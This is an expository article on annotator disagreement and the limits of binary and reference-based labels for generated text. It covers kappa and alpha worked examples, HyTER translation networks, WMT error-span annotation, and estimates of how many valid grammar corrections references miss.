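# Annotator disagreement and the limits of binary labels for generated text with many correct answers

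## Labels, valid answers and annotator agreement

In text generation, a computer program produces text such as a translation, a summary, an answer to a question, a corrected sentence or a software fix. To measure how well the program works, researchers run it on a set of inputs, and people called annotators, or raters, label each output. The simplest kind of label is binary, with two values such as correct and incorrect, and the program's score is the share of outputs labeled correct. Most inputs have many correct outputs, which makes labeling harder.

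An input's valid set is all the outputs that would be correct for it. Suppose someone asks for a one-sentence summary of this message from a dental practice: "Your check-up next Tuesday will be at 11:00 instead of 9:00. Please bring your insurance card." The valid set includes "Your check-up next Tuesday is now at 11:00", "The dentist will see you two hours later than planned on Tuesday", and dozens of other sentences. It doesn't include "Your check-up next Thursday is now at 11:00", which gets the day wrong. For most inputs, nobody could write down the whole set. Its boundary is also blurred. For example, whether a summary may leave out the insurance card depends on what the person wanted the summary for.

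### Comparing with a reference, or asking a person

The easiest way to label an output is to compare it with a reference, a text that someone wrote or chose in advance as a correct answer. Suppose the reference for the dentist's message is "Your check-up next Tuesday is now at 11:00". The false summary about Thursday shares seven of its eight words with the reference. The true summary about the dentist and the two hours shares only one of its twelve, "Tuesday". A program that scores summaries by counting shared words will therefore score the false one higher.

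Measures used in practice are more refined but have the same weakness. BLEU counts the short runs of words that an output shares with its references. In *Text Generation*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found it in 69 of the papers they reviewed, more than any other automatic measure. They also found that most datasets supply a single reference for each input, so an output that expresses the right meaning in other words scores low even when people would accept it. As Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from Disagreement*, language researchers knew from the start that a single target text could not be the objective truth in translation or summarisation. They used references because comparing an output with them costs almost nothing.

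The alternative is to have a person judge the output. A human reader can accept a wording that nobody foresaw, which is why Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, called human judgement the gold standard for nearly all such tasks, though they noted that it is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Among the papers that Becker and colleagues counted, 22 used a rating scale, ten asked annotators to pick the better of two texts, and only three asked a yes-or-no question. Picking the better of two texts doesn't establish whether either is correct, so to assess correctness, someone has to judge each output on its own. People differ in these judgements, just as they differ in how they word an answer.

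### How a label comes about

An annotator begins by reading the input and the output. This takes seconds for a text message but can be most of the work for a long report, and if the material is specialised, the annotator must also understand it. Celikyilmaz and colleagues describe a task in which a program writes the sentence that cites one scientific paper in another. An annotator has to understand both papers to judge that sentence, so the researchers used experts in the field instead of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

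Next the annotator searches the input for evidence that supports or contradicts each claim in the output. This search is slow and easy to stop too early. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when annotators reconsidered their labels, 69.3% of the changes went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one annotator had found a problem that the other had missed. An annotator who misses a contradiction accepts the output, so a hurried first pass tends to make a system look better than it is.

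The criterion is the rule for what counts as correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. The interviewees attributed most errors to good-faith mistakes, made when people got tired or took shortcuts such as judging the mood of a text from its keywords without reading it closely. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, cites research in which flat payment per item rewarded speed over care. Tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgements, which James says may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. This is plausible, since two hurried people can easily take the same shortcut.

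After applying the criterion, the annotator must choose one of two labels, neither of which records doubt. Someone who is 55% sure that a summary is faithful gives the same "yes" as someone who is certain. An annotator can also label the same borderline case differently from one day to the next. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

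In the last step, aggregation, the project combines several people's labels into a single gold label, which later users take as the truth for that item. Uma and colleagues describe the usual procedure for large collections, in which experts provide two or three labels per item and then settle differences by discussion or through a further judge. Experts are too expensive for very large projects, so many teams collect labels from a crowd, which costs much less, and take the majority vote. Voting reduces errors when annotators make mistakes independently. If each of three such annotators mislabels one output in five, the majority is wrong on about one in ten. Voting does not correct a misreading that all three share, and the resulting label does not show how close the vote was. An adjudicated label can also be one that no annotator chose. Uma and colleagues show a photograph with the gold label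 "street" for which every annotator had chosen "inside city".

### Measuring agreement

Nobody has the true labels, so teams usually check annotators against each other. The simplest measure is the percentage of items to which two annotators gave the same label, but it can make them look much more reliable than they are. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 outputs as follows.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
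|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| A rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 outputs out of 100. But each of them accepts 90% of everything, and two people who accepted 90% at random, without reading, would also agree most of the time. Both would accept in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both would reject in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and e for the agreement expected by chance,

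kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these annotators were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows that they agreed on only five of the 15 outputs that at least one of them rejected, which explains the low kappa. Agreement on rejected outputs is also what matters most to anyone who wants to know which outputs are wrong.

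Kappa depends on the mix of outputs as well as on the annotators. If the same two people had both accepted 45 outputs, both rejected 45 and split on ten, their raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. James notes that researchers call the resulting combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". As wrong outputs become rarer, kappa tends to fall even if the annotators work as carefully as before, which makes it awkward for evaluating good systems. It also becomes unstable. By a common approximation, the standard error in the first example is about 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.77. James recommends that researchers always report such intervals.

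Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but works from disagreements instead of agreements. It can also handle any number of annotators, missing labels, and disagreements of unequal weight. For the table above, alpha is 0.45. Many evaluations report no such figure. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a count in which 18% of 135 papers on text generation included any analysis of agreement.

How much the figures can vary inside a single project is clear from Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained language models on false statements and gave the models' outputs to two annotators, who worked independently and did not know which training had produced which text. One batch held 660 short answers about capital cities. The other held 240 narratives about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. These are some of the results before adjudication:

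| What the annotators had to judge | Outputs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of answer about a capital city | 660 | 99.4% | 0.988 |
| Whether the narrative asserts arrests for arson | 240 | 100.0% | 1.000 |
| Whether it gives an unsupported figure for a cause | 240 | 99.6% | 0.798 |
| Whether it overstates people's legal status | 240 | 90.8% | 0.558 |
| Whether it is responsive | 240 | 52.5% | 0.122 |

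The annotators differed four times in 660 on the capitals, always over whether an odd answer was "invalid" or merely "other". They differed 114 times in 240 on responsiveness, so Tian and Rizoiu reported no result that relied on that label. The same two people labelled the same 240 narratives for arson arrests and never disagreed, so the main cause must be the question rather than careless annotators or difficult texts. Under the arrest rubric, they counted assertions that the text affirmed and excluded mere mentions, denials and quotations that the text did not endorse. Responsiveness seems to be more a matter of degree, and two sensible people can draw the line in different places.

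The row on legal status is a real case similar to the worked example, with 91% agreement but a kappa of only 0.56. In the row on unsupported figures, a single disagreement in 240 lowered kappa to 0.80, mainly because such figures were so rare.

High agreement shows that a labelling process is reliable. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes reliability as necessary but not sufficient for good labels, since annotators can consistently agree on wrong ones. Teams can also raise agreement in ways that make the labels a less accurate measure of what they wanted to study. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team could not agree on how to count interrupted exchanges, so it enlarged the unit of text. The change was expected to improve agreement, but it meant that a remark the jury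 had heard three times was counted only once.

### Why annotators disagree

A kappa of 0.44 doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement, and the remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated every label with low agreement as an error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or from items that nobody could have settled. Disagreement has at least four distinct causes, and the dentist's message can illustrate them all.

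Some disagreements are oversights. For example, a summary says a check-up was moved "from 11:00 to 9:00" when the source gives the times in the opposite order, and one annotator misses the swap. He would correct his label at once if he were shown the sentence again. Oversights are common even among people who know the task well. The two annotators for *ArabiGEE* (2026), a scheme for explaining Arabic grammar errors, had designed the scheme themselves, but they still differed on 28% of 1,000 word pairs. About 60% of those differences were oversights, such as a missed label. The rest, about 11% of all pairs, came from different interpretations.

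Other disagreements come from ambiguous text. If the practice sent its message on a Friday, some patients will take "next Tuesday" to be four days away and others eleven, so a summary that gives a date will be right for only some of them. Uma and colleagues quote a planning dialogue in which one speaker wants an engine hooked up to a boxcar and then says "send it to Corning". "It" could be the engine or the boxcar, and the speaker may not have cared which. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models disagreed with one another far more on texts that had divided human annotators than on texts where the humans agreed. This suggests that not all such splits are random slips. But the cause could be either the texts or the instructions, because every annotator, human or machine, had the same instructions.

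Annotators also disagree when they lack context. Suppose a summary reads "Your check-up at the Mill Road practice is now at 11:00", but the original message doesn't mention a road. The claim may well be true, but annotators can't check it from the text they have, so strict annotators will reject it and generous ones will accept it. More training will not fix this. Harvey and colleagues, who call the condition "impossibility", advise changing or filtering the data. Another option, discussed in the section on summaries, is to add a third label for claims that need outside knowledge.

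Finally, the criterion may be underspecified. The question "Is this summary correct?" doesn't settle whether a summary that leaves out the insurance card is incorrect. Both annotators understood the message in the same way and disagree only about what counts as correct. This may be the most important cause of disagreement about the outputs of current chatbots. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) categorized disagreements in datasets of human comparisons between language-model responses. They traced most of them to underspecified requests or the style of the responses, rather than to simple noise.

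Most published lists of causes of disagreement also include personal values. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of offensive language in which subjectivity of this kind was the main cause. When annotators judge whether a text is correct, their values probably affect the label mostly where the criterion is incomplete. For example, an annotator who cares about completeness will reject the summary without the card if the instructions let her.

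In practice, annotator error and real differences of opinion occur together, and separating them takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. They then reviewed their own labels and each other's. The 500 items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. Annotators found errors of their own in 37.6% of the items and rejected each other's labels in 51.6%. A good deal of the apparent difference of opinion was error, though much real difference remained.

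### Three views of what to do about it

Many researchers want to remove the disagreement. They think each item has a true label, which annotators perceive with some noise, and that clearer guidelines, training and adjudication will reveal it. There are also practical reasons to want a single label. Some of the people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their items were genuinely ambiguous but had to deliver one gold label for each, because the next stage of their work required it. Label errors also affect the scores of the systems under test, as a later section explains. The high rate of slips in *ArabiGEE* and *VariErr NLI* is good evidence for the true-label view, since a second look caught many of them. But in a study of word classes that Uma and colleagues recount, annotators marking words as nouns, adjectives and so on kept disagreeing over cases like "stone" in "stone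 lion", even as the guidelines became more detailed.

Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, argues for keeping disagreement as information. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (2022), she defined human label variation as plausible variation in annotation, which excludes errors such as attention slips. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She grants that a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as the capital of Italy. This fits the near-perfect agreement on capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's study. For other questions, she wants projects to publish every annotator's labels and test systems against the whole distribution. A soft label records this distribution as the share of annotators who chose each option, such as 60% for "correct" and 40% for "incorrect".

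*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly treats split labels as a sign of coexisting interpretations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers statistical support. Its case study traced disagreement to stable habits of individual annotators and to pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed, patterns that random noise would not produce. But an annotator's stable habit may be a consistent mistake, and a soft label of 60% looks the same whether five careful people split over an ambiguous sentence or two of the five overlooked a number. Plank herself calls separating errors from real variation an open problem.

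The remaining view is that the annotators were given the wrong question or too few options. On this view, people should be able to choose two labels if both can be right. In *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), each annotator makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every category, so the record for an item is a set of labels, and the framework measures agreement between these sets. *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments labelled for several variables, shows how accepting two answers can raise measured agreement. Annotators first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the variable. They then reviewed their differences, corrected errors and marked the cases in which both answers were correct. Counting these cases as agreement brought the figure to at least 72% for every variable.

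Narrower questions can work just as well, as the perfect agreement on arson arrests shows. But Tian and Rizoiu point out that a narrative without an arrest claim may still be incorrect or unresponsive, so this question covers only part of what a reader would want to know. Extra answer options don't fix a vague criterion either. Their annotators could mark a case as uncertain but still disagreed on responsiveness almost half the time.

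## Translation: writing out the correct versions of a sentence

When a single reference is too narrow and human judges disagree, one option is to write down every valid answer once and have a computer compare each output with the full set. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried this for translation in *HyTER*. They argued that measures such as BLEU correctly calculate the distance between an output and its references, and fail only because they have too few references. If every correct translation were listed, a perfect output would always match one of them, and a flawed output would differ from its nearest match only by its errors.

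### From phrases to networks

Nobody can type out billions of sentences, so Dreyer and Marcu built a web tool in which annotators wrote alternatives for short phrases and then combined them. In their example, the Spanish phrase is "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi". The annotator starts with "primer ministro" and types "prime-minister", "PM", "prime minister", "head of government", "premier" and any other translations they can think of. The tool stores these on a card named [PRIME-MINISTER]. The [ITALIAN] card needs only one entry, and [SILVIO-BERLUSCONI] has two, the full name and the surname alone.

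The annotator then builds larger cards by dragging smaller ones into patterns. The title has two patterns: "the [ITALIAN] [PRIME-MINISTER]" and "the [PRIME-MINISTER] of Italy". The whole phrase has three, because the name can come before the title with a comma, or after it with or without one. With the five named entries for "primer ministro", the count is as follows.

| Card | What the annotator enters | Versions |
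|---|---|---|
| [PRIME-MINISTER] | 5 wordings | 5 |
| [ITALIAN] | 1 wording | 1 |
| [SILVIO-BERLUSCONI] | 2 wordings | 2 |
| [THE-ITALIAN-PRIME-MINISTER] | 2 patterns | (1 × 5) + 5 = 10 |
| Whole phrase | 3 patterns | 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 |

Thirteen entries give 60 phrases, and a sixth wording for the office would add another 12. The Spanish phrase is six words long. A 24-word sentence made of four such phrases would have 60⁴ versions, or about 13 million, even if the phrases always came in the same order. A sentence made of six would have about 47 billion.

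Many of the counted strings barely differ. For example, "prime minister" and "prime-minister" are separate entries. Treating them as one lowers the count for the phrase from 60 to 48, and the count for the four-phrase sentence from 13 million to about 5 million.

The result is a network in which every route from the first word to the last is one translation. Dreyer and Marcu call such a route a path.

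### What the annotators produced

Dreyer and Marcu tried three protocols on 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words and came from a 2010 evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST. Each sentence already had four human and five machine translations into English. At least three annotators worked independently under each protocol.

| Annotators | What they started from | Median paths per annotator, Arabic | Median paths per annotator, Chinese |
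|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of the foreign language | The original sentence | 770,000 | 100,000 |
| Native English speakers | The best human translation | 140 million | 170 million |
| Native English speakers | The best human translation and three others | 590 million | 7.8 billion |

Native speakers of the foreign language needed about two hours per sentence, and native English speakers about two and a half. Dreyer and Marcu concluded that the English speakers were the better value because they built much larger networks and are easier to find. But someone who works from an English translation adopts the translator's interpretation of the original. If the Arabic sentence is ambiguous, the network may contain a hundred million ways to express one reading and none to express the other.

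The researchers then merged the annotators' networks in two ways. The first, a plain union, keeps each annotator's paths unchanged. The second also swaps parts between networks when two annotators translated the same source words and had at least one wording in common. In their example, it adds "the approval level was practically zero", which neither annotator had written. With all annotators combined, the plain union gave the median sentence 21 billion paths for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese. Swapping parts raised these medians to 210 billion and 850 billion.

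The annotators must have differed enormously in how many versions they produced. For Arabic, the median for a single annotator was 1.5 million paths. A plain union can't contain more versions than the annotators' lists combined, so a total of 21 billion means that on a typical sentence at least one person probably produced over a thousand times as many as the median annotator. Some of that gap may reflect different opinions about which wordings are acceptable, but much of it could be due to patience, since adding one more entry to a few cards multiplies the total.

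Scores depend much less on the size of a network. When Dreyer and Marcu added a third annotator's work, the distances from translations to the network changed by no more than 1%. They concluded that two or three annotators are enough. That takes 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence, or roughly 800 to 1,500 hours for all 204 sentences.

Some of the paths were wrong. The researchers took the closest path in the network to each human and machine translation, and showed the resulting 1,836 paths to three English speakers. For 90% of the paths, at least one speaker judged the sentence grammatical, or 96% if "grammatical but slightly odd" counts. This test was lenient, since a path needed only one of the three to accept it, and nobody checked whether it kept the meaning of the original. But some rejections were for tiny faults. All three speakers rejected a sentence that said "withdrawing US force" instead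 of "forces".

### Distance to the nearest correct version

The score, HyTER, is the smallest number of edits that turns an output into any path in the network. With x for the output and Y for the set of all paths,

u(x, Y) = min [ d(x, x′) + L(x′, y) ]

where x′ is any permitted reordering of the output and y is any path in Y. The first term, d, counts the moves needed to reorder the words. The second, L, counts the words that one must then insert, delete or replace. Dividing the result by the length of the nearest path gives the final score, and a perfect translation scores 0. The program doesn't write out the billions of paths to find the minimum. It expands only the parts of the network that its search reaches, so without reordering it needs 0.03 seconds per sentence for one annotator's network and 0.285 seconds for the combined ones.

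The output "the Italian premier Berlusconi" is one of the 60 phrases, so it scores 0. If the only reference were "Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister of Italy", the same correct output would need six edits. "The Italian president Berlusconi" is one edit away from the nearest of the 60 phrases, which is four words long, so it scores 25%. But the formula gives every edit the same weight, so an output that only dropped "the" would also be one edit away.

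Dreyer and Marcu tested the score by checking how clearly it separated human from machine translations on 82 of the sentences in each language. They put all measures on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst) and divided the average score of the machine translations by that of the human translations.

| Measure | Humans, Arabic | Machines, Arabic | Ratio, Arabic | Ratio, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
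| BLEU, one reference | 59.9 | 69.1 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| BLEU, three references | 41.5 | 57.4 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| HyTER, finer union | 17.9 | 34.4 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
| Human raters | 5.3 | 50.4 | 9.57 | 11.12 |

HyTER does clearly better than BLEU by this ratio, but the ratio somewhat overstates its advantage. For Arabic, the gap between humans and machines is 16.5 points under HyTER and 16.0 under BLEU with three references. HyTER's ratio is higher mainly because both of its averages are closer to zero. The lower scores are still an improvement, because a good translation ought to score close to zero, but they aren't evidence that HyTER separates good translations from bad ones much more sharply than BLEU, and the human raters separated them far more sharply than either metric.

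Results on individual sentences were mixed as well. Dreyer and Marcu compared each measure with the number of edits experts needed to correct the machine output by hand. For single Chinese sentences, the correlation was 0.67 to 0.71 for HyTER, depending on how they merged the networks, and 0.61 for BLEU with four references. For single Arabic sentences, BLEU with four references did slightly better than HyTER, at 0.68 against about 0.65. For documents of 64 sentences, every measure reached about 0.95 or more, and HyTER had no advantage.

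The networks were more useful for grading people. US government agencies test thousands of applicants for translation work, and Dreyer and Marcu had networks built for the passages in 195 such exams. A program that used the distance between an applicant's translations and the networks predicted the overall grade with 91% accuracy. Always guessing the most common grade for the language would have been 72% accurate.

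### Why billions of versions were not enough

If a network held every correct translation of a sentence, it would include any careful human translation. Across the whole collection, independently written human translations were on average 19% away from their networks when translated from Arabic and 34% away when translated from Chinese. In a 24-word sentence, that is four or five edits for Arabic and about eight for Chinese. Dreyer and Marcu called this "somewhat disappointing".

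About half of the edits had simple causes. Annotators had not marked words like "the" and "of" as optional where they could be dropped, had left out obvious equivalents such as "so" and "accordingly", or had spelled a name differently. Dreyer and Marcu thought software could find and fix most of these. The other half were harder to fix because they involved words that are interchangeable only in some contexts, such as "with" and "and". They expected the larger distance for Chinese because it leaves more unspecified than Arabic or English does, so translators have more to decide.

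The coverage of a set of references is the probability that a valid output is among them, and it can be low even when the set is huge. Suppose a sentence has 20 places where a translator chooses a wording, and the network includes 90% of the choices translators would make at each place. If the choices are independent, the network will contain the whole translation only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Adding rare synonyms where the network already has the common ones can double the number of paths but hardly change this figure, while leaving out one common wording excludes every translation that uses it there.

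Coverage is too low to label outputs correct or incorrect by whether they are in the network, since most human translations would probably be labeled incorrect. Measuring an output's distance from the network avoids this, but a score of 20% can mean either that a fifth of the words are wrong or that the annotators didn't foresee a good wording. The human raters gave the human translations from Arabic an average of 5, while HyTER gave them 18. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but much of the 18 is probably due to valid wordings missing from the network. Later work on grammar correction, which the next section covers, estimated how many valid answers such lists miss and did not try to complete them.

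### Marking errors without a reference

Recognising a correct translation is much easier than listing all the other correct ones. Current human evaluation relies on this. Annotators see the source text and a translation, without a reference translation, and mark the spans of text that contain errors.

The two main methods are Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and Error Span Annotation (ESA). In MQM, professional translators mark each error span, rate it minor or major, and assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. The score is the sum of the errors, weighted by severity and category. ESA is a cheaper version in which annotators mark minor and major errors without categorizing them, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. Neither method requires a yes-or-no verdict on the whole translation, unlike the hallucination labels in a later section.

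The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, has compared translation systems every year since 2006. Its 2025 round, described by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025), used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the rest. The passages, or segments, were typically paragraphs of around 100 words. Two annotators scored each one, and everyone working on a language pair also completed the same control task, from which the organisers calculated agreement. These are some of the ESA results for translation from English:

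| Target language | Seconds per segment | Annotators | Agreement (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 40.3 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 96.8 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Icelandic | 62.0 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | 23.0 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Italian | 100.7 | 7 | 0.51 |
| Russian | 68.3 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 40 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 96.2 | 39 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 56.9 | 4 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the correlation between two annotators' scores. A value of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Unlike kappa, this correlation ignores whether one annotator is always harsher than another. It also tends to be higher when the translations differ widely in quality, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a team was more careful. Still, the range is very wide for a single protocol, from 0.17 to 0.96. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the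 speed of the work nor the number of errors marked predicted agreement.

Some annotators worked suspiciously fast. The two Ukrainian annotators spent 0.3 seconds per source word, or 200 words a minute, and in that time they also had to read the translation, mark its errors and choose a score. Seeing several translations of the same source saves some reading, but probably not enough to leave time for careful checking. Even so, their agreement was higher than that of the Italian team, who took four times as long.

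The human translations were judged in the same way as the machine translations, and they finished in the leading group for only six of 15 language pairs. The human translation was alone at the top for Icelandic, 20 points ahead of the best system, but in the third group for Russian. Professional agencies wrote all of these translations, so a professional reference is not necessarily the best available answer. A measure that rewards similarity to the reference can therefore give a system a lower score for a better translation.

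Error marking also takes far less time than building networks. For Japanese, the annotators made 7,182 judgements of 19 sets of translations, which at 89.2 seconds each comes to about 178 hours. Writing networks for the same texts at Dreyer and Marcu's pace would take roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours. The networks could then score any number of new systems with almost no further work, whereas people would have to mark each new system's translations. But WMT collects new texts every year so that systems are unlikely to have seen them in training, so each year's networks would soon be out of date.

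### Who annotates, and what they see

Error marking costs little partly because annotators overlook some errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA annotators with a group who had to meet stricter requirements but worked in a nearly identical setup. It also tested a new protocol, RATE.

| Annotators and protocol | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
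|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Better-qualified annotators, ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| RATE annotators, RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

The better-qualified group marked five times as many errors under almost the same protocol. This suggests that the choice of annotators may matter more than the choice of method. Some of the extra marks may not be real errors, since strict annotators may also object to acceptable wordings. But the difference fits the pattern described earlier, in which annotators who looked again mostly found problems they had missed.

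In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), even expert annotators produced better ratings when they revised an existing set of error marks instead of starting from nothing. When an automatic system had made the first marks, revising them took only 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese to English, and 2% less for English to German.

Another approach is to show annotators several translations of the same document side by side, as in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). Annotators then need to read the source only once, and an error in one translation can alert them to the same error in another. In the study, professional translators scored ten English-to-Japanese translations of each document, one of which was written by a human. Showing three at a time instead of one cut the average time per segment by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between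 two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17.

Part of the time saving may come from marking fewer errors. The annotators marked 1.9 errors per segment when they saw one translation and 1.5 when they saw three, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. The remaining disagreement is also large. With three translations on screen, the best of the ten averaged 83.2 points and the worst 64.5, and two annotators scoring the same translation differed by almost as much as that 18.7-point gap. Even when one annotator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by about ten points on average. The rankings are usable only because they average over many segments, and the order of translations with similar scores remains uncertain. The human translation, for instance, came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

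WMT adopted the display with three translations for its 2026 evaluation. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the released data, which contain 561,481 marked error spans from 48 systems. Ten of the 16 language pairs it studied had no human reference. To create substitute references for automatic measures, the researchers had seven models translate each document and used automatic scorers that need no reference to choose the best version. On the first attempt, the scorers chose fluent text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, such as Russian instead of Kazakh, which any annotator who knew Kazakh would have noticed at once.

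They added a penalty for output in the wrong language and entered the resulting translations in the human evaluation. Annotators scored these about level with the leading systems when the program had chosen a translation by one of the two strongest models, but 14 to 17 points behind when it had chosen a smaller model's version. Among good candidates, the automatic scores did little to predict which translation people would prefer.

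Human translations written from scratch ranked first overall, although only six of the 16 pairs had human translations of any kind. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked second or eighth, depending only on whether Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores by document or by segment. The rank changed because averaging by document gives speech much more weight, since a spoken document counted as one segment while a software document could have as many as 37.

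## Grammar correction: scoring against a few reference corrections

A few reference corrections can miss many valid answers, even though a grammar corrector has much less freedom than a translator because most of the words in a sentence can stay as they are. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native British English speakers correct the same 50 essays by students in Singapore, at about 45 minutes per essay. One student wrote "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today." Two annotators changed this to "Social media plays a vital role in our lives today." Seven others each produced a different version, such as "plays a vitally important role" or "is playing a vital important role", and one left the sentence unchanged. On another sentence that Bryant and Ng examined, no two annotators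 gave the same answer.

The annotators also differed in how much they corrected, with totals ranging from 2,391 to 5,560 changes across the essays. Bryant and Ng concluded that agreement measures such as kappa are a poor guide here, because two people who write different valid corrections don't really disagree. But people also differ over whether there is anything to correct. In an earlier study that Bryant and Ng cite, three raters judged only whether each of 200 sentences was correct, and the kappas were 0.16, 0.23 and 0.40.

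### How the scoring works

Scoring programs break a correction down into edits, which are the separate changes to the original sentence, and look for the same edits in a reference. Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that are in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. The usual score combines them:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

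The formula gives precision twice the weight of recall, on the grounds that a wrong correction does a learner more harm than a missed error. If a sentence has several reference corrections, the program uses the one that gives the highest score.

Suppose a system corrects "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today" to "Social media plays a vital role in our lives today", and the only reference says "plays a vitally important role". Both replace "has been playing" with "plays", but the system deletes "important", while the reference changes "vital" to "vitally". Precision and recall are both one half, so F0.5 is 0.5, even though two of the ten annotators wrote the same sentence as the system.

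### Estimating the corrections nobody has written yet

*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) examines how many valid corrections a few references miss. Choshen and Abend took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from the same essays. They chose short sentences because every combination of fixes for separate errors counts as another correction. Fifty crowd workers, all native speakers, corrected each sentence. They were told to correct only where necessary and not to improve the style.

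Fifty answers can't include every possible correction, but they give some idea of how many are missing. One of the sentences with the most varied corrections was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." The 50 workers gave 44 different answers, 40 of which appeared only once. By a standard rule in statistics, the share of answers seen only once estimates the chance that the next answer will be new. Here the estimate is 40/50, or 80%.

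Choshen and Abend used a more elaborate method, which other researchers had developed to estimate how many variants of a gene remain undiscovered. From the numbers of answers that appeared once, twice and so on, it estimates how many corrections there are at each level of probability. It doesn't reveal what the unseen corrections are. These are the averages per sentence:

| Probability that a given person writes the correction | Number of corrections | Combined probability |
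|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| At least 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any | 1,351.24 | 100% |

The 74 or so most frequent corrections account for 75% of the probability. The other 1,277 make up the remaining 25%, so the probability of each averages about one in 5,000. Fifty answers per sentence are too few to estimate accurately how many such rare corrections exist, so 1,351 is best read as "probably many hundreds". That is far below the billions of paths in HyTER's networks, but the total matters less than the combined probability of the rare corrections. Corrections that each have a probability below 1% together account for 42% of what people write, so a short list of common answers will always miss a large share.

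Rare corrections could be mistakes, so Choshen and Abend asked three annotators whether the collected corrections were valid. The annotators judged even the rarest ones valid 78% of the time, and frequency made little difference. Some of the collected corrections are clearly wrong, such as "Other relatives may have be prone to having such diseases". If 78% of all the estimated corrections are valid, the average sentence still has just over 1,000 valid corrections.

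There are even more ways to simplify a sentence than to correct one. When Choshen and Abend repeated the exercise for simplification with 47 sentences, they estimated about 2,600 versions per sentence, and the 111 most frequent accounted for only 42% of the probability.

### What a perfect corrector would score

Let p(y) be the probability that a person who corrects a given sentence writes the correction y. A team collects M references by asking M people independently. Coverage, c_M, is then the probability that one more person's correction is already among them. A correction with probability p is absent from all M references with probability (1 − p)^M, so

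c_M = Σ p(y) × [1 − (1 − p(y))^M]

where the sum runs over all possible corrections. If 30% of people would write a certain correction, the chance that it is among the references is 51% with two references and 99.9% with twenty. If one person in a thousand would write it, the chance is 0.2% with two and still only 2% with twenty.

Now suppose that an evaluation accepts only outputs that exactly match a reference. Let t be the system's true accuracy, meaning the probability that its output is valid, and assume that its valid outputs vary in the same way as people's. An output passes only if it is both valid and among the references, so the measured accuracy will on average be t × c_M. The bias is the difference:

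b_M = t − t × c_M = t × (1 − c_M)

Choshen and Abend call this "low coverage bias". The number of test sentences doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

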